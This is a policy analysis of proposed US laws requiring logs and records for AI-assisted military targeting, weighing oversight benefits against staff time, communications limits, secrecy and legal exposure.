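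Maven does more than identify targets, and the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cuing targets to operators and ranking selected targets. That supports treating Maven as part of a weapon system, as CSIS has argued for the most capable targeting software. But the Pentagon would probably be the first to decide how to classify Maven, and it would have a reason to choose the classification with fewer duties. Naming decision-support software in the bill would remove the doubt.

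### Defences against missiles and drones

The usual argument for an exception is air defence, where a crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile and lawmakers don't want a safeguard to get the crew killed. This urgency is a sound reason to waive human approval of each interception, but a weaker reason to waive logging, because software can often record an interception without any action by the crew.

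Schiff's bill partly reflects that difference. One of its lists exempts semi-autonomous weapons and many supervised defensive systems from advance review by senior officials, but not from the duty to keep records. Another provision exempts some defences from both requirements if there is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. It covers systems used exclusively against incoming missiles, rockets, artillery and other munitions. It also covers "unmanned aircraft systems", which could mean defences against drones or the drones themselves.

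The condition about foreseeable injury assumes that the system has correctly identified its target. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A Patriot also engages aircraft, so it might not qualify as a system used exclusively against munitions. A system bought only to stop missiles could qualify and still make the same mistake, and investigators would then need data that its operators had no duty to keep.

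The other bills treat interceptors differently. The Coons–Reed bill exempts supervised systems from all its main requirements if they intercept urgent or massed attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. Kelly's bill does not prohibit such interceptors if human supervision remains part of the design, but its records clause would still apply to them as far as practicable. In the House, Don Beyer's H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would add procedures to those in Directive 3000.09, but its limitation clause exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces.

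### Who would check the logs

Under Gillibrand's bill, an official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to confirm in writing that an application met the bill's requirements before it was used. These include logging and retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". The check gives the Pentagon leverage while the contractor still wants something from it, and adding a log probably costs least at that stage.

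A check before use can become outdated. The bill requires monitoring after deployment, but does not specify when a new version of a model needs fresh approval, or whether systems already in use, such as Maven, must go back for approval. Schiff's bill handles updates better because it requires a new review when changes to a system's algorithms, targets or intended setting make it materially different from the approved version.

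Schiff's advance review also includes "secure logging to enable traceability". But most semi-autonomous weapons are excused from that review, so nobody would have to confirm before fielding that their logs worked. Under Kelly's bill, the head of operational testing would review compliance before fielding only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. An AI system that recommends targets to a person would still have to keep records as far as practicable, but the head of operational testing would not have to check that it did.

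Neither bill sets a retention period for engagement logs or gives Congress or a court a right to read them. Kelly's bill provides for an incident repository and periodic compliance reports. Schiff's bill requires reports every six months on significant operational uses, with a detailed account of critical incidents such as civilian casualties. Under such a rule, the Pentagon would have had to report any AI involvement at Minab to Congress if it judged that AI had a significant role there. But the Pentagon would write the report itself, and lawmakers could not compare it with the log unless they obtained the log another way.

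### The annual defence bill

Bills from the minority party seldom pass on their own. Their best chance is to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains that this annual law sets policy and authorises funding for most US defence activities.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and takes substantial portions from Kelly's. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) also credits Kelly with a provision on human authority over lethal force. The wording quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on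 AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) combines Kelly's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" with the Coons–Reed ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's framework would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. The requirement almost certainly comes from Kelly, since the Coons–Reed bill has no such clause and the association lists the draft's design requirements in the same order as his. The association's summary doesn't mention operator actions or the practicability qualifier. If the draft keeps the qualifier but drops operator actions, the clause would be considerably weaker than Kelly's. The exceptions matter just as much, because the Coons–Reed list would exempt many defensive systems from record-keeping if it applied to the whole framework.

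Funding also limits oversight. The committee assigned the office of operational testing to verify that systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With so few staff, the office would struggle to test whether logs survive jamming or a software update.

The House took a looser approach. A subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, listed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Unlike a logging duty, an incident programme does not cover strikes that seemed to go well, because it collects reports only after someone notices a failure. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation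 contrasts the Senate draft with a text, apparently the House committee's, that it says failed to strengthen human oversight and control. The group campaigns for such rules, but the section titles in the House draft are consistent with its verdict.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, and the House produced its own text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two versions still differed. The committee's announcement describes no individual provisions, and it remains unconfirmed whether the records clause survived the negotiations. A programme office should check the final text for the clause, any "practicable" qualifier, and the list of exempt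 systems.

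## The time, attention and staff that logging takes

Whichever wording Congress adopts, people in a targeting cell will have to follow it during operations, when they already have too much to do. Logging will add friction to their work, meaning delay, workload and risk. Very few of the officers who have complained about friction in targeting over the years were referring to logs.

### What commanders object to

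The case against record-keeping is clearest at the moment of decision. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away while a captain looks for the right box on a form. The captain may have slept badly for a week, and can't watch the video and type at the same time. Delay does immediate harm, perhaps including friendly deaths, whereas an investigator may never open the record. Since nobody knows in advance which strike will go wrong, a cell of 20 people has to log every strike, and it has no clerks to help.

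Several senior officers have made parts of this case. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. In *Remarks for National Security Law Conference* (2023), he said he was "obsessed with closing kill chains as quickly as possible" within moral, ethical and legal bounds. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The remark supports speed in general without specifying which steps to shorten. In 2026 he told Task & Purpose that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgment.

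Two Army lawyers, Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's senior lawyer, and Colonel Pete Hayden, coined the phrase "eighteenth capability gap" for a legal shortfall in the Army's readiness for conventional war. *Multi-Domain Operations*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, traces the gap to spillover from earlier experience and policy. The worry is that officers who spent two decades fighting insurgents will carry the tight restrictions of those campaigns into a war where the law requires less. An Army publication on DVIDS, the US military's media service, similarly says that senior leaders learned under detailed rules on when a commander had to take part in a decision that might harm civilians. It calls for training to break the habits they formed.

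In a critical study of this argument, Modirzadeh (2025) treats it partly as an effort to delegitimise outside scrutiny of large-scale combat. That would matter for logs indirectly, because outside scrutiny depends on records. But the lawyers' complaint is about who must approve a strike and how much civilian harm the public will tolerate, not about the time an analyst spends on a log entry.

The clearest example of an objection to oversight that does not extend to logging is *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, a defence-technology executive. They warn that rigidly requiring real-time approval could lead to both civilian and American deaths. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what the software has already classified, and they write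 that the click may become a ritual. Wesley and Poynton propose instead that a commander authorise an autonomous system for one hour, in a defined area, against enemy armour, with confidence thresholds and abort procedures set beforehand.

Wesley and Poynton want every action in that hour recorded. They list an audit trail among the commander's duties and would ban any system whose actions nobody can audit or reconstruct. The log matters more under their position than under the usual one, because if no human looks at the individual target, only a record can show whether the weapon stayed inside the limits the commander set.

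Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight" but that controls should not constrain it needlessly. He expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions in time as the software improves.

None of these statements is an objection to keeping a log, but detailed logging duties for AI are mostly still proposals, and too few commanders have worked under one to show that logging takes little time or staff. The amount to record may also grow. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, on artillery fire against enemy guns, argues that AI shifts the legal test of good faith. The test used to concern mainly what information the commander had, and it now also covers how the commander processed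 and prioritised it. An officer who wants to prove good faith afterwards has more to write down, in fighting where the enemy gun may move within minutes.

### When an entry delays a strike

A log entry delays a strike only if someone has to finish it before the next step can begin. In the invented log of target T-0412, the analyst confirmed the label at 09:43:52 and the commander approved the strike at 09:49:30, after legal advice. Suppose the analyst also spends two minutes typing out why the satellite image supports the label. If the lawyer can work without that note, it takes up the analyst's time but approval still comes at 09:49:30. If the lawyer has to wait for it, approval comes at 09:51:30.

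Some log entries take no extra work from staff. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a New Yorker report that a Maven user needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The platform can automatically record the user, the time and the contents of the screen at each click. It can't record why the analyst believed the label, which is one reason rules require people to type their reasons.

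Writing log entries can still cause delay when targets are queued. An analyst who spends two minutes writing about T-0412 starts two minutes later on T-0413. This makes no difference on a quiet night, but when targets arrive faster than analysts can clear them, each note delays every target behind it, even though no rule requires anyone to wait. A test on a slow day may therefore miss delays that would make a logging requirement unworkable on the first day of a war.

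Draft procedures in an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, show how a unit might handle this. One is a "bias flag" for AI recommendations that rest on suspect data, such as data from a partner country or a recently updated model. The flag changes what staff must document and whether a review follows, but it does not stop the strike. Another procedure requires a second officer to agree to strikes above a set level of risk. This delays the decision, so the unit must write down the maximum delay it will accept. The article offers these procedures as examples for units to trial and gives no timings.

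### Where the ninety seconds comes from

The same article includes a vignette whose decision window can be compared with the time a log entry takes. At 02:47, a recommendation arrives from a partner country's model, with a confidence of 0.94, for one of seven targets on a list that staff have been working on since the previous shift. The reader, addressed as "you", has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer gets thirty of them. The article's proposed script for that officer has five questions, which would leave six seconds for each question and its answer.

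The scenario is an illustration, and nobody timed it. It is dynamic, meaning that the target came up during the operation and may soon be gone. Even so, the partner's staff had spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits before the ninety seconds began. They could have recorded their sources and doubts during those hours, without using any of the ninety seconds.

The ninety-second figure is weakly sourced. It comes from The Cove's *The 90-Second War*, which attributes "sub-90-second decision loops" to a projection by defence analysts and acknowledges in an endnote that neither the Pentagon nor CENTCOM has validated the figure. The ninety seconds there cover the whole loop, from observing to acting, and only the later vignette gives all of them to the commander. The figure is unrelated to the 86-second average for the first day of Operation Epic Fury.

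*The 90-Second War* also calculates that humans had at most 48 seconds to review each target in the opening of that campaign, by dividing twelve hours by about 900 strikes. That limit holds only if one person reviewed all the targets in turn and nobody had looked at any of them before the war. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have had 16 minutes per target, on top of the months of planning. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) lists the belief that people approved strikes in seconds as a persistent misunderstanding of the war. Ninety seconds is best treated as a hard case that some commanders may face, and a logging rule should still be workable in it.

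### What different entries would cost at 1,000 targets a day

The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the burden. A cell of 20 people, the same size as the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, handles 1,000 targets in a day, with one log entry for each. Each person works 12 hours, which gives 240 staff-hours.

| Entry for each target | Total staff time | Share of a 90-second window | Share of the cell's day |
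|---|---|---|---|
| Typed justification, 2 minutes | 33 hours | Does not fit | 14% |
| Coded reason from a menu, 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | One ninth | 1.2% |
| Automatic capture by the software | None | None | None |

Typing the justifications would occupy almost three people for their whole shift. In a staff of 2,000, like the one from 2003, the same 33 hours would have been about 0.1 percent of the day's work. The work is the same, but AI has removed most of the people who could share it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, also in Air & Space Forces Magazine, points out that the older planning process had built-in checks because it involved many planners with different expertise. A small cell may lose those checks as well as the extra staff.

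Totals can also mislead, because staff can share the work only if the rule lets them. If a single commander had to enter the reason for each of a day's 1,000 approvals, the entries would take 2.8 hours at ten seconds each and 33 hours at two minutes each. Even without entries, one officer spending ninety seconds on each decision would need 25 hours to approve 1,000 targets, so a force at this tempo must have several approvers or settle most targets in advance. Peaks matter as well, because if 200 of the targets arrived within one hour, typed justifications would keep seven people writing without a break.

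Choosing a coded reason from a menu would be an easy compromise in many cells. But it takes ten seconds, a ninth of the window, which the officer may need for a second look at the image, and people may be tempted to pick the first item on the menu. Automatic capture avoids both problems, but it uses storage and communications capacity and makes work for engineers and for whoever later has to read what it collected.

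### What studies of paperwork have measured

Researchers in medicine have measured what record-keeping costs. Doctors also make consequential decisions at speed and then have to account for them in writing.

Sinsky, Colligan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, had observers follow 57 American doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work. Those who also kept diaries reported another one to two hours of such work each night. Most of this paperwork didn't delay treatment of the patient in the room, but it still took the doctors' time. A targeting staff that puts off its entries until the end of the shift would have less time to sleep.

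The study measured how doctors spent their time, so it can't show what they would achieve with less to write. An Australian trial tested this more directly. Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors' productivity and patient throughput*, randomly assigned shifts in five emergency departments to have a scribe, an assistant who does the doctor's record-keeping. Doctors saw 1.31 patients an hour with a scribe and 1.13 without, a gain of about 16 percent, and the typical patient left 19 minutes sooner. Documentation had therefore slowed the whole department, and giving the work to someone else recovered some of the loss without reducing the records.

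Police forces have tried using software to write reports. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 85 officers in a medium-sized American police department, who wrote some of their reports from AI drafts based on body-camera audio. Across 755 reports, the AI drafts did not significantly reduce the time taken. Language models have improved a great deal since, but an officer who signs a draft still has to read and correct it. If Maven's language model wrote a commander's justification, the commander would have to do the same, and the text might record reasons the software generated instead of the commander's own.

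As in medicine, small writing tasks in targeting add up across a day, reduce the number of cases a unit can handle, and are less of a burden when someone other than the decision-maker does them. The medical percentages don't apply to targeting, though. American medical notes also serve billing and run to paragraphs, whereas a targeting entry can be a code and a time. A doctor who falls behind can usually finish in the evening, while a headquarters under attack may have to move or may lose the people who remember what happened.

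### Whether faster planning leaves time for records

Defenders of logging can reply that AI has already saved far more time than keeping records would take. Stanley told Congress that synchronising targeting now takes hours instead of weeks. If so, a two-minute entry would lengthen a four-hour process by less than 1 percent.

The reply works for planned strikes. Much of an air campaign runs on the air tasking cycle, in which a headquarters matches aircraft to targets, usually over about three days. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes the cycle among its case studies of AI decision support. The cycle gives staff time to record why a target is on the list and how old the data are. If 900 of the 1,000 targets in the example came from such planning, staff would finish typing their justifications before the day began. Entering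 coded reasons for the 100 that came up during the fighting would take 17 minutes in total. Minab belongs with the planned targets, and nobody has suggested that its data went unchecked because staff had to hit a launcher before it moved.

The reply is weaker for a fleeting target, because the hours that planners saved last week don't give an officer with ninety seconds any more time to keep a log. Commanders may also use the saved time to strike more targets instead of keeping records, and a force that measures itself by tempo probably will. In that case, there will be time for logging only if an order sets it aside.

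Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues instead that records help a force fight, because commanders can't diagnose mistakes or refine their tactics if they can't see what shaped a recommendation. She proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a standard record of the time, model version, thresholds and supporting evidence. Software can attach all of these, so they needn't take any of an operator's time or attention. Kreps maintains that her measures would not slow the adoption of AI, but that claim is about how fast armies acquire tools, and she gives no timings for individual strikes.

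She also warns of a risk for coalitions, imagining two allied teams that share an intelligence feed. One fires on the system's recommendation while the other waits for human review, resulting in a late strike and wasted fuel. Allies could have the same coordination problem if their rules differ on which log entries must come before a strike.

Staff can do some of the writing before a decision is needed. Samuel (2026), in *Transforming in Contact*, recommends that agencies draft playbooks with assigned roles and legal checklists before a crisis, and that rapid legal teams log a short attestation for each urgent decision. The playbooks are meant for information crises such as disinformation campaigns, but a targeting cell could divide the work the same way. The lawyer would write the long reasoning once for a class of targets, then record at the time of each decision only that the conditions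 held and what was different.

### Proposals for a minimum decision time

Some reformers think a short delay is worth having for its own sake. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and the proposal would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI wants to make human authorisation the default, so that a force would have to justify removing it.

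ARI has thin evidence for its claim that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal grasp of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of its two sources is a laboratory study of driving, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting between one and 20 seconds and then reconstructed where the cars had been. Their placement of the cars stopped improving between seven and 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speed were still improving at 20. Telling a missile launcher from a water truck on a grainy feed is a different task and may well take longer.

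ARI's own example from combat also suggests that five seconds is too short. The Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and ARI concludes that with so little time, the choice between manual and automatic mode made no practical difference. However, ARI calls five seconds a conservative minimum and says that operators also need training and well-designed screens.

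The second Patriot accident of that war shows why. After the Tornado accident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before one could fire. An officer then ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. The extra step gave no protection because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what that order would do.

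There is better evidence that a pause can improve judgement when it is designed to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to wait for the advice, request it or make their own choice first followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation, though participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The study involved meals rather than missile launchers, and none of the participants was tired or afraid. Still, the result suggests that requiring a reason might do some good if the officer has to give it before seeing the software's ranking, and less if the officer only ticks a box afterwards.

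A required five-second pause is meant for deciding, but it also affects logging. Software could complete its automatic entries during the pause, and the time stamps would show whether the operator actually got the full five seconds. Entering a coded reason would take ten seconds, twice as long as the pause.

### The Beyer bill's report on force "prevented or delayed"

H.R. 9729, which Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties, would make the Pentagon report on the cost of such checks. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes the bill's purpose as ensuring that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives is looser, calling for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Wesley and Poynton note that the word "or" allows the human judgement to come well before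 the final second.

The bill would have the Pentagon set up procedures that:

- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force
- ensure some form of human oversight of intentionally lethal uses
- for five years, have a commander or operator verify each target against a source that is not exclusively AI-generated

These are oversight rules, and the bill doesn't require a log. The verification rule is the most likely to slow a strike, because someone has to complete the check before firing. The rule might not have saved the school at Minab, since an outdated entry that human analysts made in a target database would count as a second source.

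Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Defense would have to describe to the armed services committees how far the procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. This would usefully replace anecdotes about friction with some evidence. But the bill doesn't require the Pentagon to count the errors that the checks caught or to separate them from missed opportunities. A strike that an officer called off because the second source showed a playground would count as force prevented, and so would a strike on a launcher that escaped while the officer was still checking.

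The Pentagon would also struggle to write the report without logs. Staff need to know when the target was otherwise ready, and when the check began and ended, to work out how long the check delayed a strike. They can show that a check prevented a strike only if they have a record of strikes that never took place, which ordinary strike files may not contain.

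## What logging costs in communications, secrecy and legal exposure

Automatic capture saves an analyst from typing the record, but someone still has to store it, send it to a headquarters and keep the enemy from reading it. The people named in it may also worry about how a prosecutor will interpret it years later.

### Slow links and silent units

Text entries are small, but the images and video behind them are large, and many field radios are very slow. Published speeds for tactical links differ by a factor of about 200. *Evolving Military Broadband Wireless Communication Systems* (2024) gives up to 1 megabit per second for NATO-band radios in companies and smaller units. Link 16, which Western aircraft, ships and air defences use to share what they detect, runs at 31.6 to 115.2 kilobits per second, according to the Signal Identification Wiki's *Link 16*. In *Secure Command, Control and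 Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) measured 3.8 to 5.0 kilobits per second between tactical radios supplied by the Portuguese Army, about a tenth of the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem, compared with 25 to 29 megabits per second over Wi-Fi between the same computers.

Rebolo and his co-authors tested a system for controlling unmanned vehicles, and their results suggest which parts of a log such a radio could carry. Command messages needed about 250 bits per second and got through. The vehicle's full telemetry needed 32 kilobits per second, several times what the radio could handle. Opening a secure connection took about 16 seconds by radio, compared with 0.3 seconds by Wi-Fi. Tests with TCP, the protocol that most software uses to move files, gave no usable result. The three text entries for target T-0412 are closer in size to a command message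 than to telemetry. The drone video would take far longer to send, since a single two-megabyte still image would take about 53 minutes at 5 kilobits per second.

The radio also lost 1.29 percent of messages in one direction, and the system did not resend them. A log sent the same way would be missing about one entry in 80. These were laboratory tests with nobody jamming the link, so a unit in combat could expect to lose more.

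Transmitting can also reveal where a unit is. In January 2023 Russia's defence ministry blamed soldiers' forbidden use of mobile phones for a Ukrainian strike that killed at least 89 of them in Makiivka. The explanation was convenient for the commanders who had housed so many men in one building, so it is weak evidence about that strike. But armies do locate each other by radio emissions. Engineers can make a signal harder to detect by spreading it over more time and bandwidth, but the link then carries less data. A rule that required live transmission of logs would force a hidden unit to choose between breaking the rule and exposing itself.

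The bills in Congress don't require units to send logs in real time, only to keep records good enough for a review after the engagement. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) notes that an investigator can use a log entry that arrives a week late, whereas sensor data is worthless to a shooter if it arrives a second late. Units can therefore store records and forward them when a link returns.

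This works less well for small drones and munitions that destroy their own memory on impact. The control station can still keep the activation order, the settings and the software version, and the weapon may be able to send a few hundred bits about its chosen target before it hits. If the enemy jams the link in those last seconds, the unit can only record that the target data was lost.

If a drone fails to explode, the enemy may recover its data. In January 2018 Russia's defence ministry said it had decoded data from captured drones that had attacked its bases in Syria, and had used it to find the launch site.

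### What an enemy could learn from a log

One log entry usually reveals little. An enemy who read the entry for T-0412 would learn that a drone and a radar had both detected a particular vehicle and that the software had labeled it with 87 percent confidence. A thousand such entries would let an enemy work out which sensors cover which areas, what kinds of camouflage lower the software's confidence, how long approval takes, and which places the rules of engagement put off limits. A good audit trail would make this analysis easier because it already links the information by target.

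Designers of military systems already plan for such losses. Rebolo and colleagues assume that an enemy can capture almost any device in the field and extract its keys, credentials and logs. The best-known American case of such a capture is the USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship that North Korea seized in January 1968. Its crew had far more classified paper than they could burn or shred in time.

The capture of the *Pueblo* suggests a conflict between coping with lost communications and protecting secrets. Storing records locally until a link returns solves the communications problem, but the records accumulate where the enemy is most likely to capture them. Sending them back quickly leaves less to capture but increases the risk of detection. Encryption helps unless the enemy also captures the keys or an unlocked machine.

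The largest known loss of military logs, however, was caused by an insider. In 2010 WikiLeaks published more than 75,000 American field reports from Afghanistan and nearly 392,000 from Iraq, which Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with authorised access, had copied. The reports were short dated entries on patrols, attacks and casualties, and some of the Afghan ones named local people who had helped American forces. Robert Carr, the general who led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified in 2013 that he knew of no one killed because the reports had named them. Informants may still have stopped talking or fled. The monitoring group Iraq Body Count estimated that the Iraq reports contained about 15,000 civilian deaths not previously made public.

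A force can respond by letting fewer people search the whole collection, but this makes it harder for investigators and trainers to use. Not keeping an official log helps much less, because staff will still write things down. Soldiers who find an official system too slow or too exposed may also create a worse log elsewhere. Kreps describes how Ukrainian soldiers coordinated operations on WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. The apps leaked data about who was contacting whom, scattered the records, and left messages on phones that the enemy could capture. Ukraine banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024.

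Logging also gives allies a reason to worry, because a country that shares intelligence can't control which courts or parliaments may later read it. In 2010 a British court published a short summary of American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The British government had objected that the United States might share less in future, and Parliament later allowed courts to hear such evidence in secret. That case concerned interrogation, but an ally could raise the same objection to a targeting log. It might then supply a target's coordinates without saying where they came from, and the audit trail would lack a source that an investigator would want to check.

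A Dutch case shows both the secrecy objection and a partial answer to it. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Explosives stored there blew up, killing at least 70 civilians. Ten years later, officials debated whether to show parliament the aircraft's video. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nota F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (2025) warned that the video could reveal how F-16s operate, which mattered because partner countries still flew them. It still advised showing one video, because removing the operational data would reduce the risk enough.

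But removing data also makes a recording harder to judge. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), the committee that investigated the strike, complained that ministry staff had covered parts of the footage at public showings, and that viewers could not assess it properly. It asked for the originals with all technical data visible. A force can meet both concerns by showing the public an edited version and giving the full version to outside reviewers with security clearance. The public's lack of clearance is not a good reason to withhold the full version from everyone.

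### Why commanders fear hindsight

An officer who writes down a doubt may be creating evidence against himself. Under the Dutch system, a detachment commander reports to the public prosecutor after each use of weapons. If the report mentions suspected civilian deaths, the prosecutor must open a fact-finding investigation. The commander at Hawija told the committee that he considered civilian deaths possible as soon as he saw his pilots' video, and told his contacts in The Hague. The committee concluded that he should have put the suspicion in his report as well. The case shows how a concern can reach a ministry without reaching the prosecutor, though it doesn't prove that he left the suspicion out to avoid an investigation.

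Officers also have reason to think that investigators will judge them by results. By law, investigators must consider only the information available at the time of the decision. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, Broude and Levy (2019) tested whether people can do this. They gave participants the same facts about hypothetical attacks, but told some that no civilians had died and others that civilians had. The participants were Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without combat experience, according to Furze (2019) in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*. All four groups tended to call an attack unlawful when civilians had died and lawful when none had, though the tendency was weakest among the Israeli students with combat experience.

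A fair result is still possible despite the bias. One of the scenarios drew on a 2009 air strike that German officers requested against two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, Afghanistan. It killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. Germany's federal prosecutor cleared both officers, relying on evidence that neither knew at the time that civilians were there.

In *War accountability and the elusive objective of objectivity*, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, objects that a UN commission questioned the legality of Israeli attacks without carefully reconstructing the situation the attackers faced. Such a reconstruction would require good records and an investigator who understands combat well enough to read them fairly.

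The fear can still change what officers do. Levy told Furze that people who expect others to judge them in hindsight take fewer risks. A more cautious commander may spare a school or let a missile launcher escape to fire at friendly troops. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers explain why pressure alone can't prevent both errors, using the example of intelligence analysts who must decide which countries are developing nuclear weapons. Innocent and guilty countries can look alike, so analysts will make mistakes under any amount of pressure, but pressure can change which mistake they prefer. Similarly, some water trucks look like missile launchers on a grainy video. An officer who demands more certainty will hit fewer of both, and only better information or more careful attention to it will help tell them apart.

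### What accountability does to judgement

Psychologists have studied for decades whether expecting a review makes people more careful or only more defensive. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) surveys the research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. The effect depends heavily on who will ask for the explanation and when. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone they respect, whose views they don't know, and when they don't have to defend anything they have already said or done.

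*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested three ways people react to being held accountable. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view. If they don't know, and haven't yet committed to a position, they look harder for objections to their own reasoning. Once they have committed, they put most of their effort into defending their position. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, also found that accountable managers sometimes favoured information acceptable to their own colleagues over the most accurate information.

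These findings bear on how a force should collect reasons, although none of the participants was choosing whom to attack. An analyst who writes a short reason before approval, for an unknown later reviewer, works under roughly the conditions that encourage self-criticism. A commander who has to justify a strike afterward, to a superior known to want more targets, has a strong incentive to defend the decision. At Minab, officials reportedly ignored alerts for the sake of "expediency", and requiring an explanation might only have led them to give the same excuse in a more polished form.

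Researchers also distinguish between holding people accountable for how they reached a decision (process) and for what resulted from it (outcome). The law of war mainly judges process, because an attack's outcome does not reliably show how much care was taken. Many psychologists have also favoured process accountability, but later experiments suggest that its benefits depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgement in relatively simple tasks but had no such advantage in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Targeting includes both simple tasks, such as checking the date of an image, and complex ones, such as inferring a person's role from their movements.

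The largest test is in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). For ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers told volunteers, by random assignment, that they would be scored on accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible.

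| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

Another group, which was not held accountable, scored 0.41, but the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. People held accountable for their process made less accurate forecasts but wrote explanations that helped others forecast better.

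The way the researchers scored process may explain part of the gap. Half of the score counted activity, such as how often people updated a forecast and how many links they included, and the other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their explanations. A force that graded officers on how many log fields they completed could likewise reward activity more than judgement. Tetlock and Mellers report a similar worry that process accountability can become a ritual meant to deflect outside critics.

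Commanders should not answer for outcomes alone. The forecasters learned the result of about three questions a month, whereas a commander may never find out who was in a building. Luck also matters more when a person is judged on one disastrous strike than on 137 forecasts. A force could use outcomes across many strikes to find out which checks work, and judge each officer on the information and time they had. The forecasters' better explanations also support recording reasons, since a targeting staff has to pass on what it learns to the next shift.

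### When the record is missing

An officer who distrusts investigators may decide that keeping no record is safest. One British case gives this idea some support. In 2022 the BBC programme *Panorama* reported that staff at the headquarters of Britain's special forces had permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from a server in 2016, just before military police were due to examine it for evidence of unlawful killings in Afghanistan. The police investigation closed in 2019 without a prosecution, and outsiders cannot judge whether the deletion affected that result. Britain opened a public inquiry into the killings in 2023, so soldiers who had not been prosecuted faced questions again.

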